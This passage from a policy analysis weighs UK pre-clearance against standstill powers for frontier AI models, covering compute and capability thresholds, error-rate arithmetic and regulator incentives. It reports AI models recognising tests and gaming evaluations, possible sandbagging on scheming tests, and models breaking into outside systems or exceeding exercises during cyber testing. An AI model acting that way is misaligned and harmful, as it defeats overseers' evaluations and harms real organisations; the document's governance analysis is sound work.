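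## Which models would each design cover?

A pre-clearance rule must define the models it covers clearly enough for developers to tell before launch whether theirs is included. A standstill power can use a looser definition because an official names the model in the order. If the statute also requires developers to notify the regulator, that duty needs a clear definition too, but a mistake matters less because the launch can still be lawful even if the developer wrongly failed to notify.

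California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires frontier developers to publish safety information, sets criteria for officials reviewing its definitions. The criteria, set out in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, favour simple definitions that developers can apply before training or deploying a model and that outsiders can verify. A boundary for release controls must also separate dangerous models from harmless ones, which is harder. Legislators can base the boundary on training compute, measured capability, the developer's size or an official's decision.

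### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers plan it before training starts, so they know months before launch whether a model will cross a threshold. Outsiders have to estimate it unless the developer gives them access to its records. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, according to the National Law Review. The FRONTIER Act would do the same, while the EU AI Act uses 10^25.

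Recent evidence suggests that a threshold of 10^26 is too high. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had used less compute than this, including some that advanced the frontier. Under a pre-clearance rule with that threshold, Anthropic could have launched those models in Britain without clearance.

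The threshold may still have covered Anthropic's most powerful models, though this is an outsider's guess. A reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post about the disclosure, pointed out that "most" does not rule out Mythos and Fable having used more than 10^26 operations.

Kaplan attributes the low figures to algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured this by training small models with different combinations of the methods and datasets published each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth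 of the California threshold, so the figures may not hold for frontier models.

Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* puts the doubling time for training efficiency at about 16 months. At that rate, a developer could match a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train in January 2025 with 10^26 operations in May 2026 and 5 × 10^25 in September 2027. A fixed compute threshold would then miss the newer models and still cover the older, less efficient one.

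Developers also improve models after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They next use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but Radar Digital reports that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories pace themselves with limits based partly on this loss. A legal boundary based on loss alone would have treated the three Sonnet models alike, and Kaplan warns that it could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks.

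A developer can avoid a compute threshold by stopping training just short of it. It can also use a large model to write the training data for a smaller one, so the statute must specify whether the compute used by the large model counts towards the smaller model's total.

### What would a lower threshold catch?

Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would cover more of the efficient models, along with many others. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models worldwide would exceed each level. They projected the total computing power available for AI, then divided the share used for training among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

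| Threshold | Total by end of 2026 (90% range) | Added during 2026 | Total by end of 2028 (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 77 (51–119) | About 32 | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 operations | 24 (12–38) | About 17 | 81 (45–148) |

The totals are median forecasts, and the middle column is the difference between the medians for 2025 and 2026. On these figures, the lower threshold would roughly triple the number of covered models in existence but only double the number of new ones to review each year. If every review took 60 days, the regulator would have about five cases open at a time instead of three.

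These forecasts could be too low or too high. Kumar and Manning relied on a database of notable models, which leaves out obscure ones, so their medians are probably too low. But the database relies on outside estimates of training compute, and Kaplan says that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. The UK would receive fewer cases than the worldwide figures suggest, because some developers would never offer their models there, but it would receive more if each modified version counted as a new model.

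Even 10^25 might be too high. Kaplan wrote that many Claude models used "considerably less" than 10^26, so some may have used less than 10^25. Any single number will also go out of date, so someone needs the power to change it. California's legislators considered letting the attorney general adjust SB 53's definition of a developer. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, they instead settled on an annual report recommending changes to the legislature. This protects companies from sudden changes, but the threshold stays the same until the legislature amends it.

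A threshold can also move automatically. Kumar and Manning examined one that covers any model whose training run is at least a tenth the size of the largest so far. They estimated that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, although the 90% ranges run from 6 to 35. Developers would not know the current threshold unless the regulator published it, for example every three months, which would require confidential figures from every leading laboratory. A moving threshold would also exempt a model once much larger ones appeared, even if it was as dangerous as before.

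### Measured capability

A capability boundary covers models that reach a set score on tests of dangerous abilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. It stays useful for longer than a compute threshold because it covers a dangerous model however little compute the developer used to train it. However, the developer learns the score only after training, perhaps a few weeks before the planned launch.

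Test results also depend on how hard the tester tries. A developer could keep a model's score down by giving it poor instructions, few attempts or little computing power. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes recent models that keep improving as users give them more computing power per task, even well beyond the most they used on any task in training. A regulator testing on a modest budget could place such a model below the threshold, while a well-funded attacker could get much better performance from it. The statute would have to specify the test conditions as well as the threshold.

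The classified US cyber benchmark created under Executive Order 14409 shows the advantages and drawbacks of a capability boundary. Officials can base the test on real attack methods without publishing them, and developers cannot train a model to do well or badly on questions they have never seen. The test can also identify an efficient model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. But a developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered, and outsiders cannot check whether officials treat rival developers alike. A cyber test would also miss a model whose main danger is helping someone make a biological weapon.

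This secrecy is tolerable while the American scheme is voluntary, but a pre-clearance rule that relied on a secret test would leave developers guessing whether a launch was illegal. Parliament could avoid this by requiring developers to submit any model above a low, public compute threshold for a classified test, which would determine whether the model needs approval. Kumar and Manning likewise describe compute thresholds as a first filter for finding models that need closer scrutiny.

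The practical difficulty is that good tests barely exist for some dangers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's blueprint for federal legislation for giving far more detail on overriding state laws than on how to define thresholds and measure models, although the rest of the scheme depends on both.

### Company size and official designation

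Before training a model, a company can check its own accounts to see whether it meets a revenue or research spending threshold, and auditors can verify the result. It could stay below the threshold by moving its research into a separate company, so SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both count affiliates. Inflation erodes a fixed threshold, though a statute can adjust for that. The larger problem is that as training gets cheaper, companies below the threshold become able to build dangerous models.

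CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, observes that lawmakers often combine company size with compute. How they combine the two greatly affects coverage. A framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June would cover a developer only if it builds models using more than 10^25 operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The FRONTIER Act's power to issue holds has no such size test. Anthropic's framework would exempt a start-up that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, earns $100 million a year and spends $600 million a year on research, but a hold under the FRONTIER Act could stop that start-up's model.

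An official can instead designate models or developers by name, as the European Commission can with models below its compute threshold. Designation can keep up with new techniques, but only if officials notice the right models, which gives developers a reason to say little about their models. It fits a standstill power because each hold in effect designates one model. Under a pre-clearance rule, an official must designate the model before launch, when its developer may be the only one who knows about it. Officials can solve this by designating developers in advance, as happens with a few technology companies under UK merger law, so that the rule covers every major model those developers build afterwards.

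### Should the law cover developers instead of models?

The first argument for regulating developers rather than individual models is that a model is hard to define. A company may update a product many times a year, but the company changes more slowly. Some dangers also come from how the company operates, such as whether it protects its model weights from theft and how its staff use unreleased models. Anthropic's framework reflects this by requiring a risk report at least every six months that covers every model the company offers to customers, plus any much riskier model it uses internally. A size threshold would also spare start-ups and universities.

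One objection is that a company's accounts are a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A small laboratory with an efficient method might build a dangerous model, and so might a state-backed laboratory with little revenue. A large company releases many harmless models, and reviewing them all would waste the regulator's time. Critics can also argue that exemptions for small companies become riskier each year as training costs fall.

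Another objection is that a law that covers a company may not cover every incident involving it. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI is far above SB 53's revenue threshold, so the gap was in the law's definition of a reportable incident.

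Company size therefore works better for continuing duties, such as security, notification and internal monitoring, than for deciding which launches must wait. A pre-clearance rule still needs a test based on the model itself, but a standstill power depends less on such a test because the regulator could watch a short list of developers and pick out the launches that concern it.

### Fine-tuned versions, new tools and open weights

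Three cases test these boundaries. In the first, someone fine-tunes a covered model, which means training it a little further. In the second, someone gives an old model a new tool, such as software that lets it search networks for weaknesses. In the third, a company abroad publishes an open-weight model.

| Boundary | Fine-tuned version | New tool on an old model | Open weights published abroad |
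|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Covered if the law counts the original training | No change, as nobody trained the model further | Covered on paper, if the regulator can establish the figure |
| Measured capability | Covered if someone retests it | Covered if someone retests it with the tool | Covered once someone tests it |
| Developer's size | Covered if a large developer made it | Covered if a large developer added the tool | Covered only if the publisher is large |
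| Designation | Covered once an official names it | Covered once an official names it | Covered once an official names it |

Fine-tuning uses very little compute compared with the original training, but it can remove a model's safeguards. SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" frontier model, and the FRONTIER Act also covers substantial modifications, but developers can't tell from either phrase exactly which updates count. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines are clearer. Under them, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on the original developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. That threshold would exempt almost anyone who strips out a model's safeguards. A pre-clearance rule could also require approval for any change that weakens safeguards, however little compute it uses.

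New tools are harder to regulate before release because customers often add them. The regulator could approve a model for use with certain tools and require the developer to apply again before offering others, but it could not expect the developer to foresee everything that customers will connect. A threshold based on training compute would not detect new tools, because adding them does not change the model's training. A standstill power that covers launched models fits this case better, because the regulator can restrict a use after seeing what the model and tools can do together.

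Both designs would struggle most with open-weight models published abroad. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that the best open-weight model at cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the leading closed models from six to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, blocking a closed model's UK release because of its hacking ability would delay public access to a similar ability by about half a year. Companies could use that time to fix vulnerable software, but the hold could not permanently keep that ability from attackers.

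### How far could a UK order reach?

Parliament can pass laws that apply to companies abroad, and offering a model to users in the UK would be the natural basis for covering them. The EU AI Act similarly applies to general-purpose models placed on the EU market, wherever the developer is based, and generally requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. If Parliament copied that duty, a UK regulator could serve its orders on a representative in the UK.

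Enforcement depends on what the company has to lose in Britain. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there, so a regulator could fine their British businesses and ask a court to enforce an order. Compliance would be simpler than it was for Anthropic in June, because a British order could require a developer to block users by country instead of nationality. Developers can roughly identify a user's country from their location and billing address, though some people would get round the block with software that hides their location.

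If a developer has no British staff or customers, the regulator would have to act through other companies. The Online Safety Act 2023 offers a precedent. It lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, ask a court to order internet providers to block a website or payment companies to stop serving it. Parliament could similarly bar British cloud companies from hosting a prohibited model.

A UK order would also only partly protect the public. If a developer withheld a model from Britain and sold it everywhere else, a criminal abroad could still use it to attack a British hospital, while British defenders would lose a tool for finding weaknesses in the hospital's systems. This is a strong argument for coordinating with the United States, where a single order can switch off a hosted model worldwide, as the Fable 5 case showed.

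The two designs would put different pressure on a foreign developer whose own government objected to British testing, as the White House did in September 2026. If a pre-clearance rule had required AISI to test each model at that time, Anthropic and OpenAI would have had to delay their British launches or defy the White House. Under a standstill power, they could have launched in Britain on schedule unless the regulator issued a hold, and the regulator would have had little evidence to justify one without access to the models.

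## How could a dangerous model be released under each design?

A dangerous model can get past a pre-clearance rule in two ways: the law may not cover it, or the regulator may review it without finding the danger. A standstill power can fail at three points. The regulator may get no warning, may decide not to act on one, or may issue its hold too late. Neither design stops a danger unless every step works, so the share of dangerous models that each one stops is the product of the chances of success at its steps:

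- Pre-clearance rule: c × s, where c is the share of dangerous models that the law covers, and s is the chance that a review finds the danger and ends in refusal.
- Standstill power: w × a × t, where w is the chance that the regulator gets evidence of the danger, a is the chance that it then issues a hold, and t is the chance that the hold comes in time to prevent serious harm.

The regulator learns from notification alone only that a model exists. Notification raises w only if someone then tests the model or asks the right questions.

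### A worked example

These numbers are invented. Developers release 40 frontier models a year, two dangerous enough that a fully informed regulator would stop them. A pre-clearance rule covers 80% of models, dangerous and harmless alike, and reviews find 70% of detectable dangers. Under a standstill power with no duty to notify, the regulator gets a warning about 60% of dangerous models and acts on 70% of those warnings, and 90% of those actions come in time. Each review or hold delays a model by 30 days.

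| | Pre-clearance rule | Standstill power |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dangerous models stopped | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.378 |
| Dangerous models stopped per year | 1.12 | 0.756 |
| Missed dangers per year | 0.88 | 1.244 |
| Reviews or holds per year | 32 | 3 |
| Delay per year | 960 model-days | 90 model-days |

Pre-clearance stops 0.364 more dangerous models a year than standstill powers do, or about one more every 33 months. It also adds 870 model-days of delay a year, where a model-day is one day on which one model is unavailable. That is about 2,390 model-days for each extra dangerous model stopped (870 ÷ 0.364), so pre-clearance is worthwhile if releasing one such model does more harm than 2,390 model-days of delay. A model that helped cause a disaster would easily do that much harm, but one that made petty fraud slightly easier might not.

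The result depends heavily on the share of models the law covers. At 60%, pre-clearance would stop 0.084 more dangerous models a year than the standstill power, and the break-even point would rise to 7,500 model-days. Below 54%, the standstill power would stop more dangerous models and cause less delay. Coverage that low is possible, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below the compute threshold that California uses.

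Lowering the threshold helps only if the testers can keep up. Suppose it raised the law's coverage of dangerous models from 80% to 95%, but the extra work reduced the detection rate from 70% to 55%. The share of dangerous models stopped would fall from 56% to 52%.

A duty to notify could make the standstill power much more effective. Suppose the regulator learned of 80% of models this way and tested them as well as it would under pre-clearance. It would then find 56% of the dangers itself and hear about 60% from other sources. If the two sources were independent, it would have a warning in 82% of cases and would stop 1.04 dangerous models a year, close to the 1.12 under pre-clearance. This comparison favours the standstill power because it ignores that tips would also improve reviews under pre-clearance. Still, much of pre-clearance's advantage in the original example comes from better information,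 which a government can get without making every developer wait.

If dangerous models appeared once every five years instead of twice a year, the break-even point would be ten times higher, at about 23,900 model-days. But the example probably overstates the delay from reviews, because a developer that filed while still running its own tests might lose far fewer than 30 days.

### Needless refusals

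So far, the example assumes that the regulator never refuses a harmless model. Suppose instead that it wrongly refuses 5% of the harmless models it reviews, and that each refusal delays release by another 180 days while the developer reworks the model. Under pre-clearance, the regulator reviews about 30 harmless models a year, so it would wrongly refuse 1.5 of them and add 274 model-days of delay.

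Under the standstill power, about two of the three holds each year fall on harmless models. If the regulator wrongly prolonged 5% of those, the extra delay would be 19 model-days, and the break-even point for pre-clearance would rise to about 3,090. The error rate would probably be higher, because officials issue holds on models that already look suspicious. At 25%, the extra delay would be 97 model-days and the break-even point about 2,870.

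### Open weights

The timing of a hold matters far more for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. The regulator can hold a hosted model after launch and still prevent most of the harm, which is why the example sets t as high as 0.9. With open weights, it has to act before publication, perhaps without knowing the release date.

If t falls to 0.3, the standstill power stops only 12.6% of dangerous open-weight models, while pre-clearance still stops 56%. In a year when all 40 releases were open-weight, the break-even point would fall from 2,390 model-days to about 1,000. Pre-clearance would stop more dangerous models than the standstill power as long as the law covered at least 18% of the models. This margin matters because a UK rule would be hard to apply to weights published abroad.

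*Beyond the Binary* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warns against treating that as evidence of safety. Past open-weight models were also less capable than those now approaching release, so their record is weak evidence about how safe the new ones will be.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to models may undermine safety. Outside researchers can study a model more thoroughly if they have its weights, and defenders can run it without depending on a foreign company. But the paper still treats evaluation before release as an initial filter against the most foreseeable harms. Because fine-tuning can cheaply remove safeguards, a review of an open-weight model should test what the model can do without them. Users cannot alter a hosted model's safeguards, so a review should take some account of them.

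### How well do tests find dangers?

Nobody has a reliable figure for s, because researchers can count the dangers that tests find but learn of a missed one only if later testing or actual harm reveals it.

Dangerous capabilities have probably become harder to detect. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that models' awareness of being tested has already confounded some evaluation procedures. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before deployment.

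OpenAI's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), treats any one-time test of a frontier model's capabilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because users keep finding better ways to get results from a model after its release. A test can therefore show that a model is dangerous much more convincingly than it can show that a model is safe.

An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case illustrates how an apparently thorough file can leave a gap. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one argued that a model lacked the abilities needed for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises three objections:

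- A model with some strategic awareness could deliberately underperform, or sandbag, on the tests meant to detect that awareness. The safety case therefore partly assumes what it sets out to prove.
- The tests of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, are much narrower than their number suggests.
- The tests measure actions, such as whether the model changes a configuration file. A model might understand its situation without taking those actions.

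The reviewers described these as ways the safety case could fail, but did not show that the model was scheming. A regulator would often be in the same position, with a plausible objection to the evidence and no proof either way.

Tests can also be inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards after they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Whether a regulator would have stopped those models depends on who carries the burden of proof. Putting it on the developer raises s but also leads to more needless refusals.

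### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The nearest thing to a clearance review of a frontier developer comes from METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models and developers' safety claims. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. Misalignment means that a model acts on goals its developer did not intend.

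Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. After seeing examples left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

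The review was fairly light. It relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could also veto publication, although it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. A regulator with legal powers could demand more evidence. But with the same evidence, it might well have cleared the models, for a reason that will stop applying as models improve.

METR had found related weaknesses before. In March, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly over how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was, because a model that recognised the tests might behave better during them. In May, METR (2026) judged that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated AI research was very low.

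Greater access also left some questions unresolved. Anthropic shared a private version of its report and extensive other data with METR for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) added that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it. If a statute required approval for models above such a threshold, a developer and a regulator could read the same evidence and disagree about whether the rule applied.

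### Would the regulator get a warning?

A standstill power works only if someone notices the danger and tells the regulator. Developers are the obvious candidates, but they sometimes miss serious incidents. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cyber tests and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

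The search missed some relevant records. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found a fourth case in August while gathering records to share with METR. The case dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case of similar severity.

Anthropic did not know about the January incident for about seven months, so it could not have warned a regulator under either design. A pre-clearance regulator reviewing Opus 4.6 early in the year would have received a file that omitted the incident. Both designs would benefit more from a duty to search test records for incidents than from a duty to report known ones.

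Warnings can also come from rivals, customers, investors and employees, as one did from Amazon in the Fable 5 case. But few outsiders can use a model before launch, when a hold would be most useful, so w is lowest then.

### Learning before and after launch

The error model treats each release as a single decision, but a regulator can keep learning about an AI model after launch. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) studies how to divide learning between the periods before and after launch. Its mathematical model covers any product with uncertain effects, such as a drug or an aircraft.

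In the model, a product is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. The state of the evidence is the probability that the product is good, which is updated as news arrives. Before launch, the product earns nothing, and evidence comes from tests that cost money. After launch, ordinary use provides evidence at no direct cost, but a bad product does harm for as long as it stays on sale.

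The best policy for society sets three cut-offs for the probability that a product is good. To use invented numbers, a company might abandon a product before launch if the probability falls to 40%, launch it at 90%, and keep testing in between. After launch, it would withdraw the product only if the probability fell to 60%. A product at 75% would therefore need more testing before launch, but could stay on the market if it had already launched. Testing before launch lets the company learn without exposing the public, whereas withdrawing a product at 60% means giving up one that is still more likely than not to be good.

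The company would not follow this policy without intervention. It earns the same from a good product as from a bad one, so it would launch immediately and never withdraw. Henry and colleagues compare three remedies.

**Liability** makes the company pay for harm while a bad product is on sale. If the company receives all the benefits of a good product, full liability leads it to make the best choices for society. But if other people share in those benefits, full liability leads it to give up on promising products too early, launch good ones too late and withdraw them too soon.

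**Withdrawal regulation** lets a regulator order a product off the market when the evidence becomes bad enough, much like a standstill power over launched models. The company keeps what it earned before the order, but it still has a reason to test, since a product with weak evidence might be withdrawn soon after launch. Henry and colleagues show that the company tests for longer under withdrawal regulation than under liability set at a level that leads to withdrawal at the same point.

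Under **authorisation**, the regulator controls both approval and withdrawal, while the company decides how long to continue testing. This resembles pre-clearance with a power to reverse the decision later.

The best mix of approval, withdrawal and liability depends on how much a good product benefits people other than the company. When those benefits are small, the regulator should set approval and withdrawal at the ideal cut-offs and use liability to discourage companies from spending too long on unpromising products. When they are large, it should drop liability and make approval and withdrawal more lenient than the ideal, so that companies still find development worthwhile.

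Frontier models may well benefit society far more than they earn for their developers. If so, the result favours lenient authorisation without liability. But "lenient" is relative to an ideal standard that becomes stricter as the possible harm grows, so the result does not mean that a regulator should clear a model with a substantial chance of helping someone make a biological weapon.

The model's structure also implies that a regulator with both powers can do at least as well as one that can only order withdrawal, because it could always set the approval standard at the point where the company would have launched anyway. This is an argument for adding pre-clearance to a standstill power, but it relies on the assumptions that test results are public, withdrawal costs nothing, and the regulator seeks only to maximise society's welfare. These assumptions suit AI poorly, since a frontier developer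 knows much more than its regulator and businesses suffer when an AI model they depend on is withdrawn.

Regulators can't rely on later intervention once a model's weights are open, so approval should require stronger evidence than for a similar hosted model. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) examines an intermediate case, in which reversal is possible but costly and some information becomes available only after the activity starts. It identifies conditions under which a regulator should commit in advance not to reconsider its decision. Such a commitment might suit some mergers, but it would be risky for AI models because users keep discovering new abilities in them.

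*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a limited trial to learn from real use without full exposure. The regulator chooses between immediate release and a restricted test. If it chooses the test, it uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. In the paper's model, this gives the best outcome for society, while taxing developers for expected harm does not, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what each one believes. A limited trial is practical for hosted models, and developers already run early access programmes. A developer could also hold a trial on its own servers before publishing open weights, though the trial might miss what people could do by fine-tuning the model.

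### Regulators' incentives

Real officials also want to avoid blame, which affects their decisions differently under the two designs. Under pre-clearance, an official who approves a dangerous model has signed the decision and can be blamed for it. The harm from a needless delay is spread across many users, most of whom never learn what they missed. Officials may therefore ask for another round of tests even when the evidence is already good enough. If this lengthened the average review in the worked example from 30 days to 60, the break-even point would more than double, to about 5,030 model-days.

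Under a standstill power, it is easier for an official not to act. Issuing a hold starts an open dispute with a powerful company, often on incomplete evidence, and the official looks foolish if the model proves harmless. An official who waits can say, if something goes wrong, that the evidence was unclear. If this reluctance reduced the chance of action from 70% to 40%, the standstill power would stop only 0.43 dangerous models a year instead of 0.76, and pre-clearance would be worthwhile if avoiding one missed danger were worth at least about 1,260 model-days.

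Aviation gives some support to this worry. Henry and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rarely uses its power to ground aircraft. It grounded the DC-10 in 1979 after a crash in Chicago killed more than 270 people, then let the aircraft fly again after investigators blamed maintenance rather than design. American authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 only after its second fatal crash.

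But the 737 MAX had also passed the FAA's approval process, so it shows failure under both designs. The FAA delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers. A 2015 audit found that one manufacturer had approved about 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft. A regulator that must decide every case may come to rely on the companies it regulates, especially when they employ most of the experts. An AI regulator would face the same temptation, and its approval might then add little to the developer's own judgement.

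These pressures do not always work in the expected direction. AI developers are few, rich and well connected, so they can make a delay politically damaging in a way individual patients waiting for a drug cannot. Governments can also act too quickly, as the Fable 5 order suggests. Political instructions may matter more than either tendency. The CMA, for example, intervened in fewer mergers after ministers replaced its chair and asked it to do more for growth.

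### False reassurance

Clearance can weaken other safeguards. A hospital that would have tested a new model carefully might rely on the regulator's approval instead, and a developer might put less effort into monitoring once its model has passed. The regulator may also be slow to withdraw an approval, because that would mean admitting a mistake. If these safeguards weaken, a danger that the review misses may do more harm than it would have done without a review.

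Safeguards can fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's document, highlights Anthropic's disclosure of an eleven-month gap in a classifier, which the company had not noticed earlier. The disclosure led Anthropic to revise its past assessment of some chemical and biological risks. A regulator that had approved a model because of that classifier would have been relying on partly missing protection.

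Clearance could also affect developers' liability. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device protected its manufacturer from certain injury claims, but in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) it held that approval of a drug and its label did not shield the manufacturer from a claim under state law. If Parliament let developers use clearance as a defence, they would have less reason to look for dangers that the regulator had missed. A UK statute could avoid this by stating that clearance only permits release and does not certify safety, which would fit AISI's practice of not calling any system safe.

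A standstill power creates a weaker version of the same problem. Once developers must notify the regulator, the public may assume that it has approved any model it doesn't put on hold, even if nobody tested the model. People were similarly confused about whether the US government had approved Fable 5.

### Harm before release

Both designs can miss harm that happens before release, even if they work perfectly at release. The four break-ins that Anthropic found and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents all happened during testing.

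AISI's own tests have caused harm too. In one hacking exercise, Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, then its standard practice, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer enables internet access by default in such tests. A pre-clearance rule would require many more tests of dangerous abilities, so the regulator would need strict containment rules for its own staff and contractors.

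Developers also use new models for their own work before releasing them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers an unreleased system, Model 2, alongside Mythos 5. It rates catastrophic harm from misaligned models as more likely to come from use inside the company than from customers' use. Internal models may have access to the developer's code, computing systems and research, and a misaligned one could sabotage safety work or interfere with the training of its successors. A rule that applies only at release would take effect after these risks had already arisen.

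Mandatory pre-clearance could make matters slightly worse by delaying release. If a regulator takes six months to clear a model, the developer's staff and agents may use it throughout that time while the public cannot. Outsiders would have less chance to find its faults, and the developer would gain a longer lead over everyone else.

Some outside checks on internal use already exist. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes METR's pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all took part voluntarily. The *Singapore Consensus* calls for more outside visibility of internal deployments.

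Parliament could apply either design earlier, by requiring clearance before a developer gives a new model broad access to its internal systems or by letting the regulator suspend that access. A pre-clearance rule at this stage would have to define internal deployment precisely, because developers constantly run unfinished models during training and testing. A standstill power would avoid some of that difficulty, but the regulator would rely almost entirely on the developer, its staff or an embedded evaluator to warn it.

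## What would each design cost developers, users and the regulator?

Pre-clearance requires more routine work and waiting than a standstill power, because every covered model goes through it. A standstill power costs less in an ordinary year, but one hold on a popular model can be very expensive. The costs also fall on different people under each design.

| Cost | Who bears it | Which design makes it larger |
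|---|---|---|
| Preparing evidence | Developers | Pre-clearance, unless a standstill law demands the same file for every model |
| Delay to safe models | Developers lose sales and users lose a better model | Pre-clearance |
| Regulator's staff and computing | Taxpayers, or developers if the regulator charges fees | Pre-clearance for testing, standstill for monitoring and readiness |
| Late or missing UK launches | British users | Pre-clearance |
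| Interruption of a live service | Customers and the developer | Standstill |

### Preparing evidence

Leading developers already test their models for dangerous abilities and write up the results, partly because California and the EU require safety reports. If a British regulator accepted those documents, a filing might cost little more than the lawyers' time. If it required its own tests in its own format, the developer would have to repeat much of the work.

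Pre-clearance would also require developers to finish a model earlier. Developers often adjust a model and its safeguards until shortly before launch, but a regulator can only review a fixed version. A late improvement could make part of the file submitted for review out of date, so the developer might hold the improvement for the next release. Under a standstill power, a developer could keep improving the model until launch day, though a cautious one would still prepare a file in case the regulator asked for it.

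### How many models would a UK regulator review?

The AI Security Institute's testing record gives a minimum for the number of systems a regulator might have to assess each year. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers research on more than 30 frontier systems over two years, or about 15 a year. Narayan (2025) had already put the total at over 30 that October in a parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence*. Narayan (2026) repeated the figure in another answer the following April, so it is clearly not a running count.

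A law would probably cover more models than AISI has chosen to test. Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies about 32 new models worldwide above 10^25 operations in 2026. They also cite a count from early 2025 of six such models in two months, a rate of 36 a year. Suppose developers offer three-quarters of the 32 in Britain, and each model later has one update that needs a review half as long as the first.

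| Basis for the estimate | Arithmetic | Full reviews a year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's testing record | 30 ÷ 2 | 15 |
| New models above 10^25 operations, plus updates | (32 × 0.75) + (24 × 0.5) | 36 |
| Every language model release by four large developers | 375 ÷ 8 | 47 |

The last row uses data from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, which counted releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. The count includes many models too small for a frontier law to cover. But it leaves out all other developers, and an eight-year average probably understates the current pace.

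The middle estimate is the most useful, but it depends heavily on the rule for updates. If each model had three reviewable updates instead of one, the total would rise from 36 to 60.

### Could AISI do the work?

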